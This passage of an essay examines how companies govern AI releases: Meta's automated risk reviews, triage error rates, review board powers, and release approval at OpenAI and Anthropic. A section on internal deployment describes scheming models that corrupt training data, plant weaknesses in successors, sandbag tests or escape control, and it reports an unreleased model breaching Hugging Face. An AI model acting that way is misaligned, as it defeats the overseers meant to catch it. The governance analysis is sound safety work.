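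If the documents were accurate, Meta was returning to product teams a decision that had belonged to outside assessors. Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that the company mainly evaluates them on other things, including how quickly they launch products. He told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, because people can only do so much, but that the system would also need human checks.

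Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would handle novel and complex issues. It gave Fortune (2025) a similar statement without confirming or denying the details of NPR's report. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system would apply rules that people had written in advance, such as when a product must delete data. Issues that the system flagged, or that no rule covered, would go to a person.

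If people write the rules and software applies them, Sherman can claim that humans are in control, and Allyn and Bond can still be right that no human looks at most projects before launch. The accounts differ more importantly on who asks for a human review. In the documents, the product team generally does, whereas Sherman described a system that refers unresolved issues automatically. Sherman's version is much safer for an engineer under pressure to ship, because she doesn't have to volunteer her own project for a delay. But even an automatic referral depends on the engineer's questionnaire answers.

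In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which summarises a New York Times report. AI would review low-risk updates, with human audits afterwards, while people would continue to review products with high or novel risks. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) reports that Meta cited a shift to AI but declined to say how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance. The team belonged to an organisation that revamped Meta's privacy programme, partly to uphold a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator. There is little precedent for how regulators will treat automated reviews at a company under such a settlement.

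It is less clear whether the assessors kept their power to delay a launch. EMARKETER, a market research company, noted in 2025 that The Information, a technology news site, had reported in February that Meta's privacy teams might lose authority over such decisions. An assessor who can find a problem but not delay the product is back in the position of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

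The fullest recent account comes from Meta. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, describes a programme in which AI does the first pass in most cases and experts double-check its accuracy. He wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, which helps explain why. Even if the total were only 20,000 and people examined a tenth in depth, they would have 2,000 cases to review.

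Protti reports that risks are detected earlier and safeguards are more consistent. He gives no figures for how often the system misses a serious risk. "Double-checking" could mean anything from reading every result to sampling a few. He is also defending his own programme, as some of NPR's anonymous sources may have been defending their jobs.

Meta's 2026 programme partly answers Krieger's objection, because its software now scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. This could make triage depend less on how an engineer describes her own project in a questionnaire, since software that reads the code could detect that a feature collects people's locations even if she didn't mention it. The software would still miss anything that isn't in the code or the proposal, such as which customers the sales team has in mind.

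### Ten missed projects in a thousand

Neither Microsoft nor Meta has published an error rate, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 AI projects, 100 of them high-risk. Its questionnaire catches 90 of those and wrongly escalates 90 of the other 900.

| | High-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Left with the product team | 10 | 810 | 820 |
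| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

This is a good questionnaire. The review board examines 180 projects instead of 1,000, a manageable workload even though half are false alarms. The ten high-risk projects among the other 820 are a harder problem. They stay with their engineers without outside review, and each has a record on file stating that it didn't need any. Only one in 82 of the unreviewed projects is high-risk, so a manager who checks a handful will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

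The company might check a random 5% of the 820 projects, or 41. Each of the ten missed projects has a one-in-20 chance of being in the sample, so the company would find half a case on average. The chance that it finds none of the ten is about 0.95^10, or 60%. More often than not, then, the company will find no mistakes and report to its executives that triage is working.

That report would rest on very little evidence. Even if 56 of the 820 projects were high-risk, a check of 41 would find none of them about one time in 20. A clean sample of this size can rule out a very bad questionnaire, but it can't distinguish an excellent one from one that misses dozens of high-risk projects.

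The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on which projects are high-risk, that the person checking can recognise them, and that the missed projects are randomly distributed. Mistakes are likely to cluster. A product manager who understates risks in her answers will do it for the launches she cares about most, which may also be the ones that reach the most people. Other clusters come from gaps in the questionnaire. If all ten missed projects give an agent access to customers' bank accounts, and no question covers this, the company can find them all after discovering one, by adding the question and putting it to the other 819 teams.

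### How to catch more of them

If the company checked a random 20% of projects, or 164, it would find two of the ten on average and have about an 89% chance of finding at least one, but the other eight would still go unreviewed. Random checks are therefore a good way to measure how well a questionnaire works, but catching most of what it misses this way would take many reviews. Smaller checks become more informative when repeated. If the company runs the 5% check on four similar batches of projects, the chance of finding nothing in any of them falls to about 13%.

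A company can find more misses with the same number of checks by choosing projects where mistakes are likely. Suppose the portal records when a team changes an answer after seeing that the original would trigger a review. If 82 of the unreviewed projects have such changes, and five of the ten misses are among them, checking those 82 will find all five. A random check of 82 would find one on average. Many teams will have corrected an honest mistake, so the company shouldn't accuse a team just because it changed an answer. The company also needs to keep some random checks, because teams that learn which behaviour attracts attention will avoid it.

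Another remedy is independent classification, in which someone outside the product team decides the risk level. This doesn't have to be slow. One person spending half an hour on each of the 820 forms that the questionnaire had cleared would need about ten weeks, spread over the year. That person should be free to contact the team and read its design documents, because otherwise the classification would depend entirely on the engineer's description, which may be misleading.

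A champion could do the triage, but preferably for a team other than their own. In Microsoft's IT division, engineers name the relevant champion on the form. This doesn't necessarily mean they choose a lenient one, since there may be only one suitable person, but a company could easily have the portal assign the champion instead. A champion from another team will know less about the product than a colleague would, but that is usually acceptable for triage, which only decides whether a project needs a longer look.

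Penalties for misreporting are harder to get right. If the company checks 5% of unreviewed projects, a team that lies on its form has a 95% chance of not being caught, and a mild reprimand won't outweigh a bonus for launching on time. But engineers who fear harsh penalties will escalate anything doubtful. If false alarms rise from 90 to 300, fewer than a quarter of the projects sent to the review board will be high-risk, and the board will either fall behind or start skimming.

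It makes sense to punish only knowingly false answers to factual questions, and to let teams correct a form without consequences before a check begins. The penalty should also fall on whoever gained from the false answer. This will often be the product manager whose targets include the launch date, even if a junior engineer typed the answer. If a company disciplines only the engineer, others will learn to leave the form to somebody else.

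None of this helps when a project becomes riskier after the team has filled in the form. For example, a tool that summarises customer-service calls might pass triage because it only saves people from taking notes. Six months later, a client could start using the summaries to decide which call-centre workers to dismiss. The code would have hardly changed, but the tool would now affect people's livelihoods and meet the first of Microsoft's triggers.

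To catch this, the company has to repeat triage when something important changes, such as the underlying model, the kind of data, the users or the actions the system can take without approval. Microsoft now requires teams to identify which capabilities or uses of their system would need further assessment. It also reviewed its image generator MAI-Image-2 more than once, as the model moved to a platform for outside developers and into the consumer application Bing Image Creator. Protti writes that Meta monitors whether its protections keep working as products evolve, and tracks changes in the law.

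Software can detect some of these changes. If an agent gains permission to make payments, the release system can reopen the questionnaire and block the update until the team has answered it. A new use by a customer is harder to spot. The company may hear of it only from a salesperson or a complaint, so sales and support staff also need a way to reopen the questionnaire. A team can also end up with a very different product after twenty minor updates in a year, none of which would justify a review on its own. The questionnaire should therefore compare the system with the last version that someone outside the team examined.

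## Giving a review board the power to stop a project

Sending a risky project to the review board helps an engineer only if the board has the power to act. A product manager with a launch date will want to know what happens if the board says no. If the company has never written that down, the most senior person in the room will probably decide.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices a company faces when it creates such a board, with arguments for and against each option. They consider both internal boards, made up of employees, and external ones, made up of outsiders. They didn't test which designs prevent harm, and they doubt that one design would suit every company.

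### Advice or a binding decision

An advisory board is much easier to create, because no executive has to give up any power. Product teams may also be franker with people who can't block their launch. But the advice has to reach somebody who wants to take it. Schuett and colleagues think seniority matters especially on advisory boards, whose members depend on executives taking them seriously.

The researchers expect boards with binding powers to be more effective and a more credible sign that the company means what it says, but they also expect many companies to refuse to create one. An external board can sign a contract with the company that makes its decisions legally binding, although a company that breaks the contract may only face a financial penalty. As of 2023, the only ethics board with binding powers the researchers knew of was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may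 post on Facebook and Instagram, not on which products Meta may launch.

An internal review board gets its power from company rules, which executives can change, and it can hardly sue its employer to enforce them. The rules can still matter a great deal day to day, especially if the release software blocks a launch until the board's approval is on file. A product manager who wants to launch without approval then has to ask someone to remove the block, which is harder to do quietly than ignoring a memo.

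A board's voting rules can matter as much as its formal powers. Suppose seven members of a ten-member board attend a meeting and four vote against a launch. Four votes are enough to refuse the launch if the rules require a majority of those present, but if they require a majority of the whole board, which is six, the board has made no decision. Schuett and colleagues warn that high voting thresholds can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction keeps a product off the market if release requires the board's approval, but otherwise the product ships.

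In many cases, the board can approve a launch on conditions, such as switching off one feature or retesting the model in a month. Conditions are often the most useful thing a board produces, because they specify exactly what the engineer has to achieve. But they tend to lapse after launch unless each has a named owner and a date.

A binding decision can also allow an override. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the directors overturn an external board's decision by the same voting majority as the board's. If the board needed two-thirds to refuse, the directors would need two-thirds to go ahead.

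If a review board has no binding powers, members who lose an argument can complain publicly or resign. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an outside ethics board of 11 people. In 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine members resigned. The resignations embarrassed Axon but effectively ended the board after three years, so its members could put pressure on the company this way only once.

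### Choosing members, and Google's council of 2019

Most boards need technical, legal and ethical expertise, and Schuett and colleagues also want members from groups that AI systems have tended to harm. The boards they compared mostly had between 10 and 20 members. A large board can split into panels and take more cases. A small board reaches agreement more easily, but a single member with a conflict of interest has more influence.

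Companies can easily underestimate how much time reviewing projects takes. Suppose a board of 12 receives 180 projects a year, as in the triage example, and three members spend ten hours each on every project. That is 5,400 hours a year, or about nine hours a week for each member. If the members are volunteers who can spare only two hours a week, each reviewer has a little over two hours per project, enough to read a summary and ask a few questions but little more.

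Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it in 2019, before workload could become a problem. The council had eight outside members, who were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Employees petitioned for the removal of two controversial appointees, and a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he was resigning in protest at the way Google had set up the council.

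Schuett and colleagues blame the collapse partly on the appointments. They recommend that a board's first members be chosen by a separate committee with enough time and expertise to vet candidates, as happened with Meta's Oversight Board. This seems sensible, though a company could take the vetting too far and appoint only uncontroversial people, who may raise few objections once on the board.

The episode provides little evidence about whether a review board can stop a dangerous product. The council closed before it could review anything, and with four meetings a year it could not have examined individual launches. Its role was advisory, so Google's managers would have made the launch decisions even if the council had succeeded.

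### Independence from the product's managers

Employees on an internal board have managers, appraisals and careers to think about. Schuett and colleagues note that they have less protection than outsiders if they recommend something unpopular, and that senior management can disband the board. But employees know whom to ask when a product team's account doesn't make sense, whereas outsiders may need months to learn how the company works.

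In a review of its board's first five years, IBM (2024) lists the general manager of product management for data and AI software among the members. She knows the products well and can probably get her division to carry out the board's decisions, but she may also have to judge a product that her division wants to sell. IBM doesn't explain in the review whether members step aside in such cases.

The simplest safeguard is to bar people from voting on a launch that affects their own targets or their manager's. The product's managers can still attend to answer questions and correct mistakes, then leave before the vote. The company can also protect board members from reprisals. Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of how that member decided a case.

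A company that funds a board year by year can also compromise it by threatening to stop. Meta funds its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, and the board's annual budget is $20 million. Few companies would spend that much on an internal board, but they could at least prevent the divisions whose products it reviews from controlling its budget.

### When the board reviews a project

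Ali and colleagues found that reviewers who see a product late can ask only for quick changes. A board that reviews the product at the planning stage can ask for larger ones, but it has nothing to test yet, so it has to rely on what the team intends to build.

Some of the boards described in Hadley and colleagues' interviews dealt with this by reviewing projects at several checkpoints and sending comments back to the developers each time. Several interviewees wanted the board involved from the planning stage. This takes longer. At one health organisation, full approval for a tool that worked with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

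A company in a hurry could manage with two reviews. At the first, the board and the team would agree on which tests the product must pass and the passing scores. At the second, the board would mainly check the results. The CV-screening team would then have known months ahead that it had to compare results for men and women, and its manager could not have put off the comparison until the next version. The board would also find it harder to invent new objections in the final week.

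A limited release can provide evidence that neither review can. The board might let a few hundred people use a product, then decide on the wider launch after seeing what goes wrong. This works when early mistakes are small and reversible, so it is a poor way to learn whether a model can help somebody build a weapon.

### What the board may see

Schuett and colleagues list several ways a company might mislead its board, deliberately or not, such as leaving something out, sending the papers late or hiding an important result in a very long document. They recommend combining sources, because managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative. They expect internal auditors and outside assessors to be the most objective.

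So the board needs the right to ask for more information than the product team has sent. At a minimum, it should be able to see raw test results, use the product itself and speak to the engineers without their manager present. It should also be able to order another test and charge it to the product's budget. Otherwise, the team can refuse an awkward request by saying it has no money.

Board members can also attend the meetings of important projects to get a better idea of what to ask for. Microsoft has done the reverse, inviting engineers into the working groups of Aether, its advisory committee on AI. Either way, members may grow friendly with the people whose work they judge, so it would be better if someone else led the final review.

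Schuett and colleagues also worry that other teams will leave risk assessment to the board. The board can discourage this by returning incomplete work unread and by checking the team's tests instead of running its own.

### Deadlines, appeals and records

A board without a deadline can stop a product by never reviewing it. The company therefore has to set a deadline and decide what happens if the board misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked board will approve products it hasn't examined, and clever managers will submit theirs when the board is busiest. If it counts as refusal, the board loses nothing by delaying, and executives will soon look for ways around it.

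A reasonable compromise is to keep the launch on hold but pass the overdue case to a named executive, who can give the board more time or make the decision herself. The board's time limit should start only when it has all the evidence it asked for. Urgent repairs need a faster route, because delaying a security fix for three weeks may do more harm than any bug the fix introduces. Schuett and colleagues similarly point out that a board can't respond to an emergency if only the company can call meetings.

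If a team appeals because it has new test results, the case should go back to the board, which already knows the product. If the team accepts the facts but thinks the board is too cautious, the dispute is about how much risk the company should take, and an executive should settle it. The product should stay off the market until the appeal is decided.

The product manager usually has the right to appeal, because the board's decision can delay her launch. But the board can also be wrong to approve a launch. If only product managers can appeal, executives will hear about launches the board wrongly delayed but not about those it wrongly approved. The engineer who found the problem, or the champion who escalated it, should also be able to appeal.

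The record of a decision should be short enough to read. It should identify the version of the product, the evidence the board saw, the decision, the reasons for it and any dissent. It should also name whoever must meet each condition and anyone who overrode the board. With such a record, an engineer can show a year later that she reported the problem and that somebody else accepted the risk.

Records also make later decisions more consistent. According to Reed's undated article for IBM, *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, the company's reviewers compare new projects with those the board has already considered. Outsiders rarely see such records. Meta's Oversight Board circulates minutes to its members within a week but doesn't publish them, although it has sometimes let reporters into its meetings.

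### What IBM, Google and Microsoft disclose

IBM's board, since renamed the IBM Responsible Technology Board, has a mission that includes "governance and decision-making". Reed describes a more modest role of defining, maintaining and advising on the company's AI ethics policies, but he also mentions a list of uses that require the board's approval. The board can therefore presumably refuse some projects but may only advise on others. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees it. IBM describes how the review process sets safeguards for individual projects but gives no example of the board turning one down.

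Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has the clearest power of the bodies compared here, because Google states that the forum approves model releases. Applications built on those models go through separate expert reviews and forums. Google has published its reasons for considering Gemini 3 safe to release, but its short description of the forum doesn't cover who the members are, how they vote or whether they have ever refused a model. Google DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which assesses research and projects against Google's AI principles. Google's description of its governance forums doesn't mention the council, so it is unclear whether the council can block a release or only advise the people who can.

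Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI handles the cases that its triage rules escalate. The company's most recent report describes the office's work mainly as oversight and guidance, which sounds advisory. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) more specifically describes a Sensitive Uses review as ending in "requirements", which often go beyond the company's general rules. The office also defines restricted uses, which limit what teams may develop or deploy, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The power to set requirements goes beyond giving advice, but it doesn't necessarily include the power to cancel a project.

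In one of these cases, the office set conditions on Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. One danger was that the summary would mention something the radiologist had not found. To meet the office's conditions, the product team kept the feature off until a radiologist asks for it, and made it impossible to file a draft in a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. The team also had to explain the tool's limits to customers and give radiologists a way to report problems.

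Microsoft then tried the tool with more than 100 radiologists, who used it on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with only minor edits. These figures don't measure how often the drafts were right, because a tired doctor may approve a mistake. The conditions also make the radiologist the last person able to catch an error. That may well be appropriate in medicine, but it moves some of the responsibility from Microsoft's engineers to the radiologist, not to Microsoft's executives.

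According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, Microsoft said in 2023 that it had also declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, including one that a Californian police department had requested. The review committee in Google's cloud division similarly turned down the creditworthiness product in 2019. Turning down a customer is difficult, but it is probably easier than stopping a product that a division has already built and advertised.

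| Body | Documented power | Published refusals or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's Responsible Technology Board | Approves uses on a set list; advises on policy | General description of safeguards; no refusals in its five-year review |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | Reasons for releasing Gemini 3; no refusals in Google's description of the forum |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Assesses projects against Google's principles; power to refuse unclear | None found |
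| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Sets requirements for escalated projects and defines restricted uses | Conditions for Smart Impression; the company has also disclosed refusing some applications |

These bodies may stop more projects than the few published refusals show. A product team that expects a refusal may withdraw its project, and companies have commercial reasons to keep cancelled products secret. But companies could publish yearly totals of projects approved, changed, delayed and refused without naming the projects.

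### Eight boards that people described from the inside

Hadley and colleagues provide the most detailed account of how such boards work in practice. They contacted 35 people to find 17 interviewees, and held the interviews between July and September 2023. They chose technical staff instead of executives because they wanted people who had gone through the review process. "Algorithm review board" is the researchers' term, and none of the eight boards they heard about officially had that name.

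| Sector | What the board reviewed | How it decided | How it measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects according to risk | No power to decide | Not specified |
| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide | Not yet settled |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before deployment |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet settled |
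| Health | Everything | Co-chairs | Tools registered, and the number and outcome of reviews |
| Health | Projects whose developers asked for a review | No power to decide | Not specified |
| Finance | Everything, in more depth where risk was higher | Consensus | Overdue problems |
| Finance | Everything, in more depth where risk was higher | Consensus | No public failures |

The three boards without decision power all relied on volunteers. On the three boards whose members served as part of their jobs, the board or its co-chairs could stop a project. Eight boards are far too few to prove causation, but the pattern makes sense because a company that gives a board decision power has a reason to pay people to use it properly. Two interviewees had more volunteers than they needed, while another struggled to get timely work from members who had other priorities.

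Members of several boards mostly read documents separately and met only when necessary. One board used to require developers to present their reports in person but stopped because the presentations were too hard to arrange. Another still held presentations and opened them to all the organisation's data scientists. That probably takes more time, but someone outside the board may notice a mistake.

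Ten of the 17 people said that fitting responsible-AI governance into the organisation's existing processes helped it succeed. Banks, for example, could add AI to their checks on financial models. Six mentioned support from leaders, and six mentioned developers who were open to the process. The most common difficulty, which 13 people raised, was the conflict with profit. Six said responsibility was hard to enforce, particularly where the board had no power to stop a project.

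Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective approaches, which fairly summarises what their interviewees thought. Seven of the nine people without a board said one would be promising for their organisation. But the researchers did not measure harm to patients, customers or anyone else, or compare similar organisations with and without boards. Most of the boards were in health and finance, where regulators and professional rules might keep harm down even if the board did nothing.

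The boards' own measures don't show how well they work. A board that catches 40 problems may be more thorough than one that catches ten, or it may work for a company with worse products. A company with no public failures may have an effective board, may be lucky, or may have caused harm that nobody has noticed yet. No interviewee felt entirely confident in their organisation's measures. A better study might follow similar products through boards with different powers and count the complaints and accidents afterwards, though companies would have to share data they normally keep private.

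### Models used only inside the company

A release gate controls what reaches the public, so it can miss a model that a company uses only for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment. Engineers might use a new model to write code or run experiments long before any customer sees it, and the company might decide never to sell it. The researchers expected this to become more common because a model that can speed up AI research gives a company an advantage over competitors.

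Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, think a model can do a lot of harm even without customers. They are most concerned about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. If engineers used such a system to help build the next model, it could corrupt the training data or add hidden weaknesses to its successor while appearing to work normally. They also worry that a few people with private access to a very capable system could gain a dangerous amount of power before anyone outside the company noticed.

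Ordinary triage rules could easily miss this. An internal coding assistant wouldn't obviously meet any of Microsoft's three triggers for sensitive uses, even if it wrote most of the software for the company's next model. Some policies do cover internal use. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety framework already covered significant AI agents deployed only internally, and that Anthropic's policy was meant to ensure safe use by its own employees. Microsoft recently added rules for AI applications it buys from other companies for its own use.

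Stix and colleagues propose two bodies to close the gap, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The team, made up of technical and governance staff, would test a new model for scheming and the ability to escape control before employees could use it. The team would then set technical limits on access and report its findings to the board.

That board would decide whether the company could use the model at all. If it approved, it would write a policy on who could use the model and for what. For example, safety researchers might get full access while the sales department got none. The board could later inspect usage records, audit permissions and ask for outside assessments. Software would flag unusual activity and could lock out any user that broke the rules, including another AI system.

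The researchers suggest filling the board with independent experts, who would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. For models that could threaten national security, they suggest government officials instead. Officials might notice dangers that a company would rather ignore, but they would also gain a say over private research, and some governments might want the model's capabilities for themselves.

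The proposal's main strength is that the people who want to use the model are not the ones who approve it. Its main weakness, as in the CV-screening example, is that the board would begin with a report written by the company's own staff. The board's right to order outside tests would help only if it used that right regularly. The board would also have a lot of work, including daily reviews of how employees use the model, which part-time experts could not do without a permanent staff.

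Testing is a harder problem, because the strictest safeguards would apply only after tests had found a dangerous ability, and a scheming model might deliberately do badly on them. Stix and colleagues recognise this and suggest that companies should eventually check whether their safeguards would work even if the tests had missed such a model. They present the scheme as a first prototype. Apollo also has an interest in companies ordering more tests, since Google lists it among the outside evaluators of Gemini 3.

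A company that already has a review board may not need two new bodies. It could add an approval step before a model is first allowed to change the company's code or start experiments by itself. The engineers who trained the model would then have to show their test results to somebody else before letting it work on its successor. Without this step, the decision is likely to fall to those engineers, who are keen to try the model and may see the permission as a routine setting.

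## Making executives and directors answer for releases

Some disputes go past the review board to an executive, and a very powerful model may need an executive's approval even if nobody objects. How much this helps an engineer depends on what executives and directors have agreed to do. "Executive oversight" can mean receiving reports, setting limits on risk, deciding whether to release a product, or being accountable for the result.

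Receiving reports is the lightest of these jobs. An executive might read in April that the CV-screening feature launched in March with two conditions. She can ask questions, but recruiters are already using the rankings.

Limits take effect earlier. Executives might rule that no hiring tool may shortlist women at less than 80% of the rate for men. The feature in the example shortlisted 30% of the men and 21% of the women, a ratio of 70%, so it would fail without any argument. But a limit works only for harms that somebody foresaw and knows how to measure.

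Companies can let one person decide whether to release a product and hold another accountable for the decision. The accountable person has to explain the decision later and suffers some consequence if it was a bad one, such as losing a bonus or a job. This split is sometimes unfair, as when a division head insists on a launch and never has to answer for it, but the company later dismisses the engineer who tested the product.

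### Microsoft, IBM and Google

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, jointly lead the Responsible AI Council. Microsoft describes quarterly oversight meetings with the council. At last year's rate, the company would handle about 110 Sensitive Uses cases and more than 600 generative AI reviews between meetings. A council that meets quarterly can follow trends and press for policy changes, but it could decide only a few releases itself. According to Microsoft's training course, senior leaders make the final decision on the most sensitive cases, so some council members may decide releases between meetings.

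Microsoft's directors are further from the products. The company's responsible-AI leaders regularly meet the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee so that directors can follow the company's progress and consider AI when they discuss strategy and risk. The directors mainly receive reports, though they can put pressure on the chief executive if they dislike what they hear.

IBM's Policy Advisory Committee has more influence over limits. In 2023, IBM described it as a group of senior global leaders who oversee the AI Ethics Board and help set the company's strategy and risk tolerance (how much risk it is willing to accept). The board can apply a precise tolerance to hundreds of projects, but if the committee chooses a phrase such as "low tolerance for unfair outcomes", the board has to decide what it means for each project.

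The AGI Futures Council at Google deals with longer-term questions about artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Its topics include technical safety, scientific "moonshots" and international standards. The council makes recommendations to management and to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its members are senior managers and Alphabet directors, so they are partly advising themselves. This could give the recommendations more weight than an outside panel's, but it also makes the council unlikely to tell the directors anything management doesn't want them to hear.

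| Body | Described role | Nearest job |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Council | Quarterly oversight meetings | Receiving reports, probably with some say over policy |
| Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Regular contact with responsible-AI leaders | Receiving reports |
| IBM's Policy Advisory Committee | Oversees the ethics board; helps set strategy and risk tolerance | Setting limits |
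| Google's AGI Futures Council | Recommendations on long-term benefits and risks | Advising those who set limits |

None of these descriptions includes the authority to decide on individual releases or a named person accountable for one. This is reasonable for most products, because a company that launches thousands of AI features can't take each one to its president. But a company releases only a few powerful new models a year, and one bad decision could do enormous damage, so the chief executive has the time and a good reason to decide on each release personally.

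### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI has two overlapping sets of rules for its most capable models. The *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy on the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law.

In the process OpenAI described in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It then estimates the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto.

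The directors' Safety and Security Committee is above the leadership and oversees these decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. This decision right is stronger than anything in the table above, but the committee can use it only if it learns about the concerns before the launch.

OpenAI's rules also bar it from deploying a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But somebody has to judge what is acceptable, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for a "holistic" judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Test scores inform that judgement but don't settle it, partly because a test may not reveal everything a model can do.

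In August 2026, this process began to affect a model called Astra. Tests over a few days showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day. In the same period, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both events as reasons for strengthening the company's monitoring and securing its research environments.

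By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and considered the question settled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* made Astra the first model designated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during the development of a model at this level, even if the company never plans to release it.

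OpenAI has since released Astra. Under its rules, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation, and leadership would have decided that the safeguards were good enough. The designation alone doesn't show whether the group and leadership agreed or whether any director considered a delay.

For engineers, the most useful part of this process is the standard of proof. In early August, it was enough that the tests could not rule out that Astra was dangerous, and nobody had to show that it was. James, the intern who tried to slow down a harmful feature, had to show that the feature was harmful.

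Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, but the company still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra two weeks later.

### A release decision at Anthropic

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The current version of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

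Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other employees then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any resulting plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead.

After approving the report, the two of them must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and in 2023 it planned for the Trust to elect a majority of the directors within four years. In an ordinary case, the approval procedure doesn't require the consent of the directors or trustees, though they can object, and directors can ultimately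 replace a chief executive.

Anthropic's directors and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds when other companies' models already exist. For example, Anthropic might find that a new model would help criminals break into computer systems, but that they could get almost the same help from a rival's model. The marginal risk would then be small even though the total risk was high.

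This is a sensible place to require more approval, because "someone else would do it anyway" is a convenient argument for anyone who wants to launch. But people can disagree about what counts as a major role. A chief executive who wanted to avoid the extra approval could emphasize the model's benefits to medicine and say less about competitors. The directors and trustees would still see the report and could challenge this, though perhaps only after the decision.

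Marginal risk became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It therefore separates what it expects to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the new reports allow Anthropic to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds. The change leaves more to executives' judgement, because fewer decisions follow automatically from a fixed limit.

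The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the directors approve them after consulting the Trust. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report; other staff comment on it |
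| Who decides? | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| When must directors approve? | They oversee decisions; no routine approval in the passages described here | When marginal risk plays a major role, together with the Trust |
| Who can stop or reverse it? | The directors' Safety and Security Committee can delay a release | The directors and the Trust can each withhold approval in marginal-risk cases; in others, the directors have only their general authority over management |

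Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every release. If it launches a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, so a launch between reports still has at least one named approver.

### Why an executive should decide

The case for giving executives the decision starts with the powers they have and engineers lack. The engineer who tested the CV-screening feature couldn't move the launch date, compensate the customer or pay for five more weeks of work, but an executive could. The executive can also compare the risk with others the company has accepted, whereas the engineer may have seen only one product.

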